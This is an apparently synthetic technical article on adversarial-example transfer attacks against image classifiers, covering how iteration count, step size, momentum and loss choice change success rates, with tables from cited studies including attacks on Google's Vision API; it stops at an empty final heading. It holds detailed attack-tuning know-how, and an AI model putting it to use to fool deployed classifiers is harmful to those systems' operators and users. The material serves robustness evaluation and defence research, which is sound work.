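# How attack settings change the transfer of gradient-based adversarial examples: iterations, step size and momentum

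## How a transfer attack works and which settings it has

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly, within a fixed limit, so that a machine learning model misclassifies it. Most research uses photographs and image classifiers, which are neural networks that sort pictures into a fixed list of classes. The change is a faint pattern spread over the whole picture. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, fooled the classifier GoogLeNet with a change no larger than the smallest difference an 8-bit image can record. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, point out that random noise is far less effective, even when it is much stronger. The attacker's pattern works because it follows the model's gradient, which gives the direction and rate at which a small change to each pixel would raise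 the model's error.

Computing that gradient requires access to the model's weights, which the owner of a commercial classifier has little reason to share. In a transfer attack, the attacker instead builds the adversarial example using the gradients of a model they do hold, the surrogate, and then submits the finished image to the victim, the model they cannot see. Goodfellow and colleagues noted that models with different architectures and different training data often misclassify the same adversarial example, a property called transferability. Kurakin and colleagues demonstrated this on a small scale by printing a clean picture and some altered copies and pointing a phone app at them. The app recognised the clean print as a "washer" but misclassified altered ones, although the attack had not used the app's own model.

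### What the attacker may and may not do

In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access to the victim model, including its weights and gradients. All other attacks are black-box, and Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, classify them by what the attacker gets back from the victim. In a score-based attack the attacker reads the victim's numerical outputs, and in a decision-based attack only the final label. Both usually need many queries. A transfer attack needs none, because the victim receives only the finished image. In a hybrid attack, the attacker queries the victim to train a surrogate that imitates it, but Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, set this approach aside because the number of queries becomes impractical on large datasets.

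Under these rules the attacker cannot try several settings on the victim and keep the best one. The attacker has to choose settings by testing on other models or out of habit, and researchers in this literature have mostly done the latter.

### The optimisation problem and the sign step

Write $x$ for the original image, $y$ for its correct label and $J(x', y)$ for the loss, a number that grows as the model's prediction for an image $x'$ moves away from $y$. (The usual loss is cross-entropy, minus the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct class.) The attacker wants the image with the highest loss among all images close to the original:

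$$x^{adv} = \arg\max_{x'} J(x', y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x' - x\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

The expression $\|x' - x\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any single pixel value, so the constraint allows every pixel value to change by at most ε, the perturbation budget. The images that satisfy this constraint form the ε-ball around $x$. The usual budget is 16 when pixel values run from 0 to 255, which is written as 16/255 when they run from 0 to 1. The attacker aims to raise the victim's loss, but $J$ is the surrogate's loss, the only one the attacker can compute.

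The fast gradient sign method, FGSM, answers the problem with a single step:

$$x^{adv} = x + \epsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x J(x, y))$$

The sign operation replaces every positive entry of the gradient with +1 and every negative entry with −1, and leaves zeros unchanged. Each pixel value with a nonzero gradient then moves by the full budget ε, however small that gradient is. Goodfellow and colleagues justified discarding the magnitudes by considering a linear model with weight vector $w$. Adding a perturbation η to the input changes this model's output by $w^\top \eta$. If no entry of η may exceed ε in magnitude, the largest possible change comes from moving every entry by ε in the direction of its weight's sign. With $n$ inputs and weights of average magnitude $m$, the output moves by $\epsilon m n$. A colour image of 299 by 299 pixels has about 268,000 inputs, so changes too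 small to see can add up to a large change in the output.

This single step is optimal for a linear classifier such as logistic regression, but for a deep network it is an approximation that gets worse with distance from $x$, and sixteen grey levels is a fairly large distance. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) describes FGSM as designed for speed rather than for finding the best perturbation.

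Kurakin and colleagues introduced the obvious refinement in their physical-world paper under the name "basic iterative method"; the transfer literature calls it I-FGSM. The attacker takes many small steps of size α and recomputes the gradient after each one:

$$x_0^{adv} = x, \qquad x_{t+1}^{adv} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\left\{ x_t^{adv} + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x J(x_t^{adv}, y)) \right\}$$

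The clipping function pulls every pixel back to the nearest permitted value after each step. For pixel values between 0 and 255 its definition is

$$\mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\{x'\} = \min\left\{255,\; x + \epsilon,\; \max\{0,\; x - \epsilon,\; x'\}\right\}$$

With a budget of 16, a pixel that starts at 100 may end anywhere from 84 to 116, and if a step carries it to 120, clipping returns it to 116. A pixel that starts at 250 may go down to 234 but only up to 255, the highest value in an 8-bit image. The formula enforces both the attacker's budget and the valid range of an image. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) treats the second limit as a practical necessity for FGSM too. In the CleverHans software library, this limit was a configuration setting, according to the *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016), so a careless user could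 produce pixel values that an ordinary image file cannot store.

Most later attacks build on MI-FGSM, the momentum method that Dong and colleagues introduced. It differs from I-FGSM only in that each step follows the sign of an accumulated gradient, in which past gradients keep a weight μ, instead of the sign of the current gradient alone.

### The settings and the default recipe

The budget ε is better treated as a fixed constraint than as a setting, since a larger budget lets any of these attacks change the input more. Within a given budget, the attacker has six choices to make.

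| Setting | Symbol | What it controls | Default in MI-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iteration count | T | number of update steps | 10 |
| Step size | α | how far one step moves a pixel | 1.6/255 |
| Momentum decay factor | μ (some papers write γ) | weight of the accumulated gradient in the next step | 1 |
| Starting perturbation | $x_0^{adv} - x$ | change to the image before the first step | none |
| Starting momentum | $g_0$ | accumulated gradient before the first step | zero |
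| Gradients per step | none fixed | how many gradients the attack combines before it moves | 1 |

The last three settings are easy to overlook because they look like part of the basic algorithm's definition, but they can also be changed. *Bag of Tricks to Boost Adversarial Transferability* (Zhang, Yao and Wang, 2024) presents one variant that uses extra images starting from uniform random noise, and another that computes the initial momentum from several points around the original image. *Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks through Variance Tuning* (Wang and He) increases the number of gradients per step. Its attack, VMI-FGSM, corrects each gradient with 20 more, sampled around the image from the previous step. It therefore needs about 21 gradient evaluations per step, each consisting of one forward and one backward pass through the surrogate, while MI-FGSM needs one.

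As Wang and He explain, several attacks with separate names are the same algorithm at different settings. VMI-FGSM becomes MI-FGSM when its sampling neighbourhood shrinks to nothing, MI-FGSM becomes I-FGSM when μ is 0, and I-FGSM becomes FGSM when T is 1 and the single step uses the whole budget. A table that compares FGSM, I-FGSM and MI-FGSM therefore reports an experiment on T and μ.

The default settings are ε = 16/255, T = 10, α = 1.6/255 and μ = 1. Only the budget ε goes back to the original iterative attack by Kurakin and colleagues. They moved each pixel by 1 per step and took the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε steps, which is 20 steps for ε = 16. This number was a heuristic, meant to be enough to reach the edge of the ε-ball while keeping the amount of computation manageable. They kept ε at or below 16 in their later experiments because people see such a change as slight noise, if they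 see it at all, and because attacks within that budget already succeed often.

The rest of the recipe comes from the MI-FGSM paper, published at a conference in 2018. Dong and colleagues set ε to 16, T to 10, μ to 1.0 and the step size to ε/T, and started from the clean image with zero momentum. They tested μ from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1 and found that success on unseen models peaked at around 1.0. They also tested T from 1 to 10, so the value that became standard was the largest in that test. Both tests used a single surrogate, Inception v3. In the same paper, they used 20 steps against defended models. They used 20 or 40, depending on the budget, in their winning entry to a 2017 competition for targeted attacks, where the attacker must produce one chosen wrong class.

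Later authors varied these settings less. Wang and He say they follow the earlier attack setting and give the same four numbers. Zhang and colleagues observe that papers after MI-FGSM took T = 10 as the default, and they use it as their own baseline before varying it. In their February 2026 benchmark of more than a hundred attacks, Wang and colleagues still use the recipe for untargeted attacks, citing common practice. For targeted attacks they raise T to 300 and leave the step size at 1.6/255. The steps could then add up to many times the budget, so clipping has to enforce the budget as well as the 0-to-255 pixel range, which is all it enforces under the untargeted recipe.

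### Success on the surrogate and success on the victim

The standard measure is the attack success rate, the share of adversarial examples that a given model $f$ misclassifies. For a set $\mathcal{A}$ of adversarial examples, where $x_i^{adv}$ has the correct label $y_i$,

$$\mathrm{ASR}(\mathcal{A}) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|} \sum_{x_i^{adv} \in \mathcal{A}} \mathbb{1}\left(f(x_i^{adv}) \ne y_i\right)$$

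The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. For a targeted attack, the condition becomes $f(x_i^{adv}) = y_i^{*}$, where $y_i^{*}$ is the class the attacker chose.

The formula can overstate an attack's success. A victim that misclassifies a clean image will usually misclassify the adversarial version too, and the formula counts that error as a success for the attack. Dong and colleagues avoided this by using 1,000 images that all their models classified correctly before the attack. Without this precaution, an inaccurate classifier looks easy to attack. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, one adversarially trained victim misclassifies about 40% of the images under each of FGSM, I-FGSM and MI-FGSM, and it would probably misclassify many of those images without any attack.

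Because the formula applies to any model, authors report it for the surrogate as well, and there it tends to be spectacular. Dong and colleagues built adversarial examples on Inception v3 and tried them on three other normally trained networks, with these success rates in per cent:

| Attack | Inception v3 (surrogate) | Inception v4 | Inception-ResNet v2 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 72.3 | 28.2 | 26.2 | 25.3 |
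| I-FGSM | 100.0 | 22.8 | 19.9 | 16.2 |
| MI-FGSM | 100.0 | 48.8 | 48.0 | 35.6 |

I-FGSM and MI-FGSM succeed about equally often on the surrogate, but MI-FGSM succeeds more than twice as often on every victim. FGSM has the lowest success rate on the surrogate, yet it beats I-FGSM on all three victims. Someone choosing between these two by surrogate success would therefore pick I-FGSM, which transfers worse. Dong and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, in which the iterative attack finds a weakness specific to the surrogate that other models may not share.

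The same pattern is clearer on newer architectures. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, Wang and colleagues measured a success rate of 99.6% for I-FGSM on the surrogate and 7.5% on ViT, a vision transformer, whose design differs considerably from a convolutional network's. FGSM reached only 49.2% on the surrogate but 11.9% on ViT. The benchmark's "average" column understates FGSM's advantage in transfer because it includes the surrogate. I-FGSM trails FGSM by 2.6 points on that average (27.7% against 30.3%) and by 7 points when the surrogate is left out.

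### Why defenders care

People who build or audit classifiers run these attacks to measure how robust a model is, and a badly set attack overestimates it. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) show this for the white-box case in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*. They trained an Inception v3 network on adversarial examples from a one-step attack (adversarial training, still a common defence) and then attacked it at ε = 16. Against a one-step attack aimed at the class with the lowest predicted probability, the network kept 73.9% accuracy, compared with 29.5% for a network with standard training. Against a twenty-step version of the same attack, it kept 1.5%, compared with 0.7% for the standard network.

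The same paper also reports that multi-step attacks transfer less well than single-step ones, and concludes that single-step attacks are the best choice against an unseen model. That advice was sound for the attacks it tested, none of which used momentum. But defenders who treated it as settled would have kept testing with FGSM and missed the stronger transfer attack that Dong and colleagues soon described.

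Dong and colleagues attacked six surrogates jointly and tested the resulting examples on a seventh model, which had been defended with a stronger form of adversarial training that adds adversarial examples from other models to the training data. On one such victim, FGSM succeeded 15.0% of the time, while 20 steps of I-FGSM succeeded 18.7% of the time and 20 steps of MI-FGSM 40.3%. I-FGSM is MI-FGSM with μ set to 0, so this one setting accounts for the difference between them. An auditor who ran only I-FGSM would have reported that the model withstands 81.3% of attacks, when the true figure was at most 59.7%.

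Default settings can also understate how well attacks transfer to commercial systems. Zhang and colleagues used VGG-16, an older convolutional network, as the surrogate for five iterative attacks and sent 100 adversarial examples from each to Google's Vision API, an image recognition service. With the default settings, the attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time on average. Changing only the settings raised the average by 11.6 points, to 35.2%. With only 100 images per attack, the rate for any one attack could be off by several points by chance. The average over five attacks is steadier, and with the default settings it was about two-thirds of what the same attacks reached with adjusted settings.

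## Iteration count in untargeted attacks

The advice to attack unseen models with a single step comes from an experiment in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, by Kurakin and colleagues. They trained four closely related networks: two copies of Inception v3 that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of the training examples, a third with a different activation function, and an Inception v4. They built adversarial examples from 1,000 images on each network, with a budget of 16, and tested them on the other three. They compared FGSM with two attacks that take 20 steps of size 1, I-FGSM and the iterative least-likely class method. The latter moves the image towards the class to which the surrogate assigns the lowest probability, instead of away from the correct one.

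They measured transfer in two ways. The filtered rate covers only images that the surrogate classified correctly before the attack and wrongly after it, and gives the share of these that the victim also misclassified. The unfiltered rate is the victim's error on all 1,000 images. Averaged over the twelve pairs of surrogate and victim, the results in per cent are:

| Attack | Filtered | Unfiltered | Unfiltered, top five | Error on the surrogate |
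|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 54 | 51 | 26 | 62–70 |
| I-FGSM, 20 steps | 39 | 46 | 17 | 73–79 |
| Least-likely class, 20 steps | 12 | 31 | 11 | 99–100 |

The methods rank in the same order in all three transfer columns, which is the reverse of their order on the surrogate. But the size of FGSM's lead over I-FGSM depends heavily on the measure. It is 15 points on filtered images and about 5 on all images, and between the two copies of Inception v3 the unfiltered rates are nearly equal. The filter probably favours FGSM, because FGSM fools the surrogate on fewer images and so is scored on a smaller, easier set. FGSM's lead widens again in the "top five" column, where an error counts only if the correct class is missing from the victim's five most probable classes. The unfiltered rates also include errors that the attack did not cause. A standard Inception v3 misclassifies about 22% of clean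 images, so only about 9 of the least-likely method's 31 points come from the attack.

Kurakin and colleagues' adversarially trained network had almost no resistance to iterative attacks by someone who had its weights. But because iterative examples transferred poorly, they said the network had "indirect robustness" against black-box attacks. They tested only one step and 20 steps, so the experiment doesn't show how well examples transfer at step counts in between.

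### What changes when T changes

Later studies measured success at many values of T. They normally hold the budget fixed and set the step size to ε/T, so the steps get shorter as T increases. With a budget of 16 levels, an attack can take one step of 16 or ten of 1.6. A pixel then reaches the edge of the ε-ball only if every step moves it in the same direction. If a pixel moves up seven times and down three times in a ten-step attack, it ends 6.4 levels above its original value, whereas FGSM would normally move it by the full 16.

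This rule also means that each value of T needs its own run. After five steps of a ten-step attack, no pixel has moved by more than 8 levels, so the image is not what a five-step attack would produce. For an attack that computes one gradient per step, testing every T from 1 to 20 takes 210 gradient evaluations per image.

Dong and colleagues fixed the step size at 1 and raised the budget from 1 to 40, so the number of steps T rose in proportion. Success on ResNet-152 grew for both I-FGSM and MI-FGSM. The larger budget alone could explain this growth, so it isn't evidence that extra steps help I-FGSM.

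### Attacks without momentum

At a fixed budget, I-FGSM transfers worse as T grows. Dong and colleagues varied T from 1 to 10 with Inception v3 as the surrogate and found that the success rate on the three unseen networks gradually fell. On each network, it was 5 to 9 points lower at ten steps than at one step, where I-FGSM is the same as FGSM.

Zhang and colleagues ran the most extensive sweep of the iteration count T in *Bag of Tricks to Boost Adversarial Transferability*. They built adversarial examples from 10,000 ImageNet images, ten per class, by running seven iterative attacks on VGG-16 with T from 1 to 20. They then averaged each attack's success rate over other networks, drawn from a pool that included ResNet-18, ResNet-101, DenseNet-121, MobileNet and the vision transformers ViT and Swin. I-FGSM's success rate fell as T grew, and it transferred worse than single-step FGSM. It succeeded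 36.1% of the time with the default ten steps, compared with 51.6% at its best setting.

Zhang and colleagues do not report which T gave that best figure. Most of the 15.5-point difference probably comes from T, though, because I-FGSM has no momentum to tune and they varied the step size by only 20% in either direction. When they later tuned I-FGSM for an attack on Google's Vision API, they used two steps.

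The February 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues fits this pattern with a different surrogate, ResNet-50. FGSM fooled VGG-16 54.6% of the time, while ten-step I-FGSM fooled it 36.5% of the time, even though I-FGSM fooled the surrogate almost every time. FGSM was ahead on all twelve victims. Its lead was largest on VGG-16, at 18 points, but only 2 to 5 points on the four vision transformers and 0.3 points on one adversarially trained model. The benchmark has no results between one and ten steps, so two or three steps might transfer even better than one.

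The rule has exceptions even with a single surrogate. Dong and colleagues tested four surrogates against six victims each, and FGSM beat ten-step I-FGSM in 22 of the 24 pairs. Inception v3 was the victim in both exceptions. With Inception-ResNet v2 as the surrogate, I-FGSM succeeded 37.8% of the time and FGSM 32.6%. With Inception v4, the rates were 35.8% and 32.7%, a difference that could be due to chance in a test of 1,000 images. Both surrogates are related to Inception v3, but that cannot fully explain the exceptions, because FGSM won when the roles were reversed.

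A more important exception appears when the attacker holds several surrogates. Dong and colleagues averaged the logits of three networks, which are the raw class scores before the model converts them to probabilities, and attacked the combined model. They tried the examples on a fourth network that they had left out. With ten steps for the iterative attacks, the success rates in per cent were:

| Victim left out | FGSM | I-FGSM | MI-FGSM |
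|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 45.7 | 72.1 | 87.9 |
| Inception v4 | 39.9 | 61.0 | 81.2 |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 38.8 | 54.4 | 76.5 |
| ResNet-152 | 35.9 | 43.5 | 69.6 |

With three surrogates, I-FGSM beats FGSM on every victim, by up to 26 points. One possible reason is that the extra steps can no longer exploit a weakness specific to one network, which fits the overfitting explanation that both Kurakin's and Dong's groups proposed. The advice to prefer a single step does not apply in this setting.

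The effect of more steps also depends on the type of budget, so results under one kind are not a safe guide to the other. Dong and colleagues also attacked six surrogates at a time under a limit on the overall size of the change (its L2 norm, the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes), with each step following the gradient itself instead of its sign. The one-step attack then beat the iterative one on ResNet-152 and on all three adversarially trained victims, by as much as 12.5 points. Under the usual limit on each pixel, twenty-step I-FGSM had beaten FGSM on those same three victims by between 3 and 4 points.

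### Attacks with momentum

Momentum prevents most of the loss in transfer that extra steps cause. In the sweep by Dong and colleagues, MI-FGSM's success on unseen networks stayed high as the number of steps rose towards ten, while I-FGSM's fell. With one step both attacks are FGSM, and ten-step MI-FGSM beat FGSM on all three networks. MI-FGSM's success rate must therefore rise before it levels off, and most of the benefit of momentum depends on taking more than one step. The sweep stopped at ten steps, so it does not show whether success would hold, rise or fall beyond that.

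Zhang and colleagues extended the range to 20 iterations. In their tests, extra steps at first improved every attack except I-FGSM. For MI-FGSM, the default scored 55.6%, close to the 56.7% of the best setting. The iteration count made similarly little difference to two variants, NI-FGSM and PI-FGSM. NI-FGSM computes the gradient slightly ahead of the current image, in the direction of the accumulated gradient. PI-FGSM spreads the part of a pixel's change that exceeds the budget over neighbouring pixels.

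By contrast, the success rate of GIMI-FGSM peaked at T = 5 in the test by Zhang and colleagues and then declined, which they attribute to poor local optima farther from the original image. GIMI-FGSM first runs MI-FGSM for a few steps, five in this test, then keeps the accumulated gradient, discards the changed image and starts the attack proper from the clean image. Counting the preliminary run, it had computed ten gradients by its peak, as many as MI-FGSM computes under the default recipe, so the early peak does not save computation. Running GIMI-FGSM for the default ten steps gives a success rate of 60.7%, only one point below its best.

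The gain from ten steps with momentum (MI-FGSM) over one step (FGSM) depends on the models. In the experiment by Dong and colleagues, MI-FGSM succeeded about 1.7 times as often as FGSM on Inception v4. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, MI-FGSM succeeded 57.9% of the time on VGG-16 and FGSM 54.6%, a gain of 3.3 points for nine extra gradient evaluations. The gain on Swin was larger, from 19.4% to 28.1%. Against DiffPure, a defence that uses a diffusion model to clean the image before classification, FGSM succeeded more often than MI-FGSM, at 15.8% compared with 13.3%.

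Some attacks that came after MI-FGSM scored lower on VGG-16 than one-step FGSM, which reached 54.6%. I-FGS²M, which gives larger gradient entries larger steps, reached 45.6%. AI-FGTM, which replaces the sign function with a smoother one and adapts the step size, reached 52.9%. VA-I-FGSM, which takes larger steps and lets the image leave the ε-ball during the attack, reached 53.2%. The table reports only one value of T, so it cannot show whether these attacks are weak against VGG-16 in general or were run for too many steps.

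### Attacks that combine several gradients per step

VMI-FGSM was the only attack in the sweep by Zhang and colleagues that kept improving as T increased to 20. Its success rate was 69.5% at the default setting and 73.8% at its best. Zhang and colleagues attribute the steady gain to how VMI-FGSM corrects each gradient using others sampled nearby, which keeps the update direction stable. EMI-FGSM, which averages gradients at 11 points along the previous direction, gained less from tuning, rising from 65.0% to 67.1%.

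VMI-FGSM needs about 21 gradient evaluations per step, or about 210 per image for ten steps. Going to twenty steps raises this to about 420 and gains at most a few points, whereas I-FGSM improves by 15.5 points with fewer steps. VMI-FGSM was still improving at the end of the range, so 73.8% may not be its maximum.

Computing more gradients per step does not guarantee that late steps are useful. In *Beyond Deceptive Flatness*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) designed an attack that searches for regions where the surrogate's loss is high and changes little nearby. At every step, it draws 20 random samples around the current image and computes gradients at four points for each, for a total of 80 gradients. Their first version added some of these gradients and subtracted others. In a ten-step run, the average of the combined gradient turned negative after the seventh step, a reversal that they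 warn can seriously weaken the attack. When they added three of the gradients again with a positive sign, the average no longer changed sign and success rose on six unseen models.

The observation concerns the steps within one run, and the comparison on six models changed the formula but kept T fixed, so neither shows that success levels off at T = 7. The comparison is also weak evidence that the change of sign was the cause. A negative average over all pixels does not show that a step lowers the loss, because the attack follows each pixel's gradient whether it is positive or negative. The repair also gave more weight to gradients from nearby points, which may improve transfer by itself.

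### What a single value of T hides

Zhang and colleagues' results on VGG-16 show how much the effect of the default ten steps varies across the seven attacks. The last column gives the number of steps they chose when tuning five of the attacks for Google's Vision API.

| Attack | Default (%) | Best setting (%) | Gain (points) | Effect of raising T from 1 to 20 | Steps against Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
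| I-FGSM | 36.1 | 51.6 | 15.5 | success falls | 2 |
| MI-FGSM | 55.6 | 56.7 | 1.1 | success rises at first | 5 |
| NI-FGSM | 57.4 | 58.6 | 1.2 | success rises at first | – |
| PI-FGSM | 60.2 | 61.0 | 0.8 | success rises at first | 18 |
| GIMI-FGSM | 60.7 | 61.7 | 1.0 | success peaks at T = 5 | 4 |
| EMI-FGSM | 65.0 | 67.1 | 2.1 | success rises at first | – |
| VMI-FGSM | 69.5 | 73.8 | 4.3 | success keeps rising | 32 |

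At the default T = 10, I-FGSM's transfer has already fallen far, GIMI-FGSM is past its peak, and VMI-FGSM has not yet reached its peak. Ten steps is about right for MI-FGSM, the attack for which Dong and colleagues chose it. The results of a comparison at ten steps therefore depend partly on how well that number suits each attack. It suits I-FGSM, the usual baseline, worst. At its best setting, I-FGSM comes within about five points of MI-FGSM.

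The gains of around one percentage point deserve little weight. With 10,000 images, the standard error of a single success rate near 50% is half a percentage point, and picking the best of many settings tends to exaggerate the gain a little. These two effects are far too small to explain the gains for I-FGSM and VMI-FGSM.

The iteration counts chosen for Google's API range from two to 32. These choices do not isolate the effect of T, because Zhang and colleagues also changed other settings for every attack except I-FGSM. For example, they raised the momentum decay factor to 1.2 for MI-FGSM and cut the number of sampled gradients to 15 for VMI-FGSM. They do not explain how they chose these values. If they tried several on Google's service and kept the best, the improvement relies partly on information that a pure transfer attacker would not have.

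An attacker who wants to use such a curve faces the same problem, because they cannot measure success on the victim and success on the surrogate is a poor guide. They can instead keep a few models out of the attack, use them as stand-ins for the victim, and choose T by the average success on them. For MI-FGSM, a sweep from 1 to 20 takes as many gradient evaluations per image as one default run of VMI-FGSM. For VMI-FGSM, the same sweep takes about 4,400 per image, so it is more realistic to test fewer values of T on a small sample of images.

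## Long runs: targeted attacks and vision-language models

Ten steps suit MI-FGSM in untargeted attacks, where any wrong class counts as a success. In a targeted attack, each step lowers the loss for a chosen class instead of raising the loss for the correct one. Targeted attacks are harder because, as *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2024) points out, an untargeted attack amounts to a targeted attack on whichever class is easiest to reach.

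One team in the 2017 competition built targeted examples on single models with ten iterations and tested 1,000 images on other models. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) reports that the images lowered those models' accuracy but were almost never classified as the intended class. Many researchers concluded from such early results that targeted transfer was extremely difficult, and some turned to methods that train extra networks for each target class.

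Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020), in *On Success and Simplicity*, argued that these judgements came too early. Previous targeted attacks had typically stopped at 20 iterations or fewer, as untargeted attacks did. When they ran both kinds for up to 300 iterations, untargeted success levelled off quickly, while targeted success needed many more steps. They objected to short runs because comparing attacks before they converge can rank them wrongly, and because a real attacker has no reason to stop at 20 steps. Running 300 iterations took about three seconds per image on one graphics processor.

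With cross-entropy loss and momentum alone, targeted success stayed poor even with extra iterations. It became substantial only when Zhao and colleagues added DI, which randomly resizes and pads the image before computing each gradient. They suggest that these random changes keep the attack from fitting the surrogate too closely. The use of only ten iterations therefore does not fully explain the near-zero rates of 2017.

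### Why the cross-entropy gradient fades

Zhao and colleagues also blamed the loss function. Write $z_j$ for the logit of class $j$ and $t$ for the target class. The target's probability and the cross-entropy loss are

$$p_t = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}, \qquad L_{CE} = -\log p_t = -z_t + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

The first term of the loss has derivative −1 with respect to $z_t$, and the second has derivative $e^{z_t} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$, which is $p_t$ again. So

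$$\frac{\partial L_{CE}}{\partial z_t} = p_t - 1$$

This derivative approaches zero as the surrogate becomes certain of the target class. The logit loss that Zhao and colleagues propose drops the conversion to probabilities and simply maximises the target's logit:

$$L_{Logit} = -z_t, \qquad \frac{\partial L_{Logit}}{\partial z_t} = -1$$

Suppose a model has only two classes, the target and one rival. The derivatives then depend on how far the target's logit is ahead of the rival's:

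| Target's lead | Target's probability | Cross-entropy derivative | Logit-loss derivative |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.0067 | −0.9933 | −1 |
| 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 5 | 0.9933 | −0.0067 | −1 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | −0.00005 | −1 |

The cross-entropy derivative shrinks by a factor of more than 20,000 between the first row and the last. An attack reaches probabilities like those in the last row early, because the surrogate is easy to fool. Zhao and colleagues conclude that cross-entropy attacks then stop improving, while attacks with the logit loss can keep pushing the image towards the target class.

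There is a gap in this explanation. The attacks they tested follow only the sign of the gradient, not its size. Their momentum method also divides each gradient by the sum of its absolute values before adding it to the total. The full cross-entropy gradient with respect to the image $x$ is

$$\nabla_x L_{CE} = -(1 - p_t)\left(\nabla_x z_t - \sum_{j \ne t} w_j \nabla_x z_j\right), \qquad w_j = \frac{p_j}{1 - p_t}$$

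The weights $w_j$ add up to 1. The fading factor $1 - p_t$ multiplies every pixel's entry equally, so it changes neither the sign step nor the normalised momentum. Rounding may still matter, because in 32-bit arithmetic the target's probability in the two-class example becomes exactly 1 once its lead reaches about 18, and the target's own term then disappears from the computed gradient.

The gradients of the two losses also differ in direction, and taking the sign does not remove this difference. Cross-entropy raises the target's logit and lowers those of rival classes, mainly the ones with the highest logits on the surrogate. The logit loss only raises the target's logit. If the strongest rivals on the surrogate differ from those on the victim, cross-entropy uses some of the perturbation to lower logits that matter less on the victim.

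One result in an earlier version of the paper fits this reading. Zhao and colleagues also tried the Carlini-Wagner loss, which works on logits but suppresses other classes as well. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, it did 20% worse on average than the plain logit loss, and they suggested that suppressing the other classes might be the reason. The reason for the logit loss's advantage is less well established than the advantage itself, because *Logit Margin Matters* (2023) gives a different explanation, which is that under cross-entropy the gap between the target's logit and the others soon stops growing.

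### Success at 20, 100 and 300 iterations

For the main experiment, Zhao and colleagues used 1,000 images from the 2017 competition's development set, which specifies a target class for each image. The perturbation budget was 16. They built adversarial examples on each of four networks with different architectures and tested them on the other three. All attacks used momentum, random resizing and padding, and gradient smoothing that imitates small shifts of the image.

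The step size was fixed at 2 regardless of T, so the image after 20 steps of a long run is the same as the result of a 20-step attack with the same random draws. One run can therefore produce the whole curve, whereas the ε/T rule requires a separate run for each T.

The targeted success rates for six of the twelve pairs, in per cent, were:

| Surrogate → victim | Cross-entropy, 20 / 100 / 300 steps | Logit loss, 20 / 100 / 300 steps |
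|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 → DenseNet-121 | 26.9 / 39.4 / 42.6 | 29.3 / 63.3 / 72.5 |
| ResNet-50 → VGG-16 | 17.3 / 27.3 / 30.4 | 24.0 / 55.7 / 62.7 |
| ResNet-50 → Inception v3 | 2.4 / 3.8 / 4.1 | 3.0 / 7.2 / 9.4 |
| DenseNet-121 → ResNet-50 | 13.1 / 17.3 / 19.4 | 17.2 / 39.7 / 43.7 |
| VGG-16 → ResNet-50 | 0.7 / 0.4 / 0.6 | 3.3 / 8.7 / 11.2 |
| Inception v3 → DenseNet-121 | 0.8 / 2.5 / 2.9 | 1.2 / 2.8 / 5.3 |

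Averaged over all twelve pairs, success with the logit loss rises from 8% at 20 steps to 20% at 100 and 23% at 300. With cross-entropy, it rises from 6% to 9% and then 10%. The two losses are only about two points apart at 20 steps, so researchers who stopped there could easily have dismissed the logit loss.

The choice of models matters at least as much as the number of steps, and more steps help little for some surrogate-victim pairs. Attacks from VGG-16 with cross-entropy never reach 1% success on any victim, and attacks on Inception v3 reach at most 9.4% from any surrogate, even with the logit loss.

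*Logit Margin Matters* re-ran the logit attack at the same three step counts, averaging over five runs. Its results are within 2.5 percentage points of the originals. From ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, for example, they are 31.4%, 64.0% and 71.8%. This shows that the numbers are repeatable, but the test was not fully independent because it used the original code and the same kind of data.

Extra steps help cross-entropy far more when the attacker uses several surrogates than with one. Zhao and colleagues attacked groups of networks and tested on a held-out network similar in architecture to some of them. Between 20 and 100 steps, average success rose from 51.6% to 87.7% with cross-entropy and from 57.8% to 88.1% with the logit loss, so the logit loss's advantage almost vanished. This suggests that a fading gradient does not always stop a cross-entropy attack early, although a group of networks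 may take longer to become certain of the target.

The same experiment shows that short runs can reverse the ranking of two losses. Po+Trip, an earlier loss that makes the gradient grow as the attack proceeds, beat cross-entropy by 5.2 points on average at 20 steps but trailed it by 3.3 at 100. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the growing gradient makes the steps too large, so the attack overshoots the best point. The sign operation is a problem for this explanation too, since it fixes the length of each step.

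A target class is harder to reach when it ranks lower in the model's predictions for the original image. In a separate test, Zhao and colleagues moved the target from the second most likely class to the thousandth. The success rate fell from 89.9% to 25.1% with cross-entropy loss and from 83.8% to 52.8% with logit loss. Cross-entropy did better when the target was the second most likely class, the case most similar to an untargeted attack, so findings from untargeted attacks may not hold for low-ranked targets.

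With 300 steps, the logit attack was also competitive with the methods that train extra networks, such as TTP, which trains an image generator for each target class. With a single ResNet-50 as surrogate and DenseNet-121 as victim, TTP succeeded 79.6% of the time and the logit attack 75.9%. With four ResNets as surrogates, the logit attack succeeded 99.4% of the time and TTP 92.9%.

### How 300 became the convention

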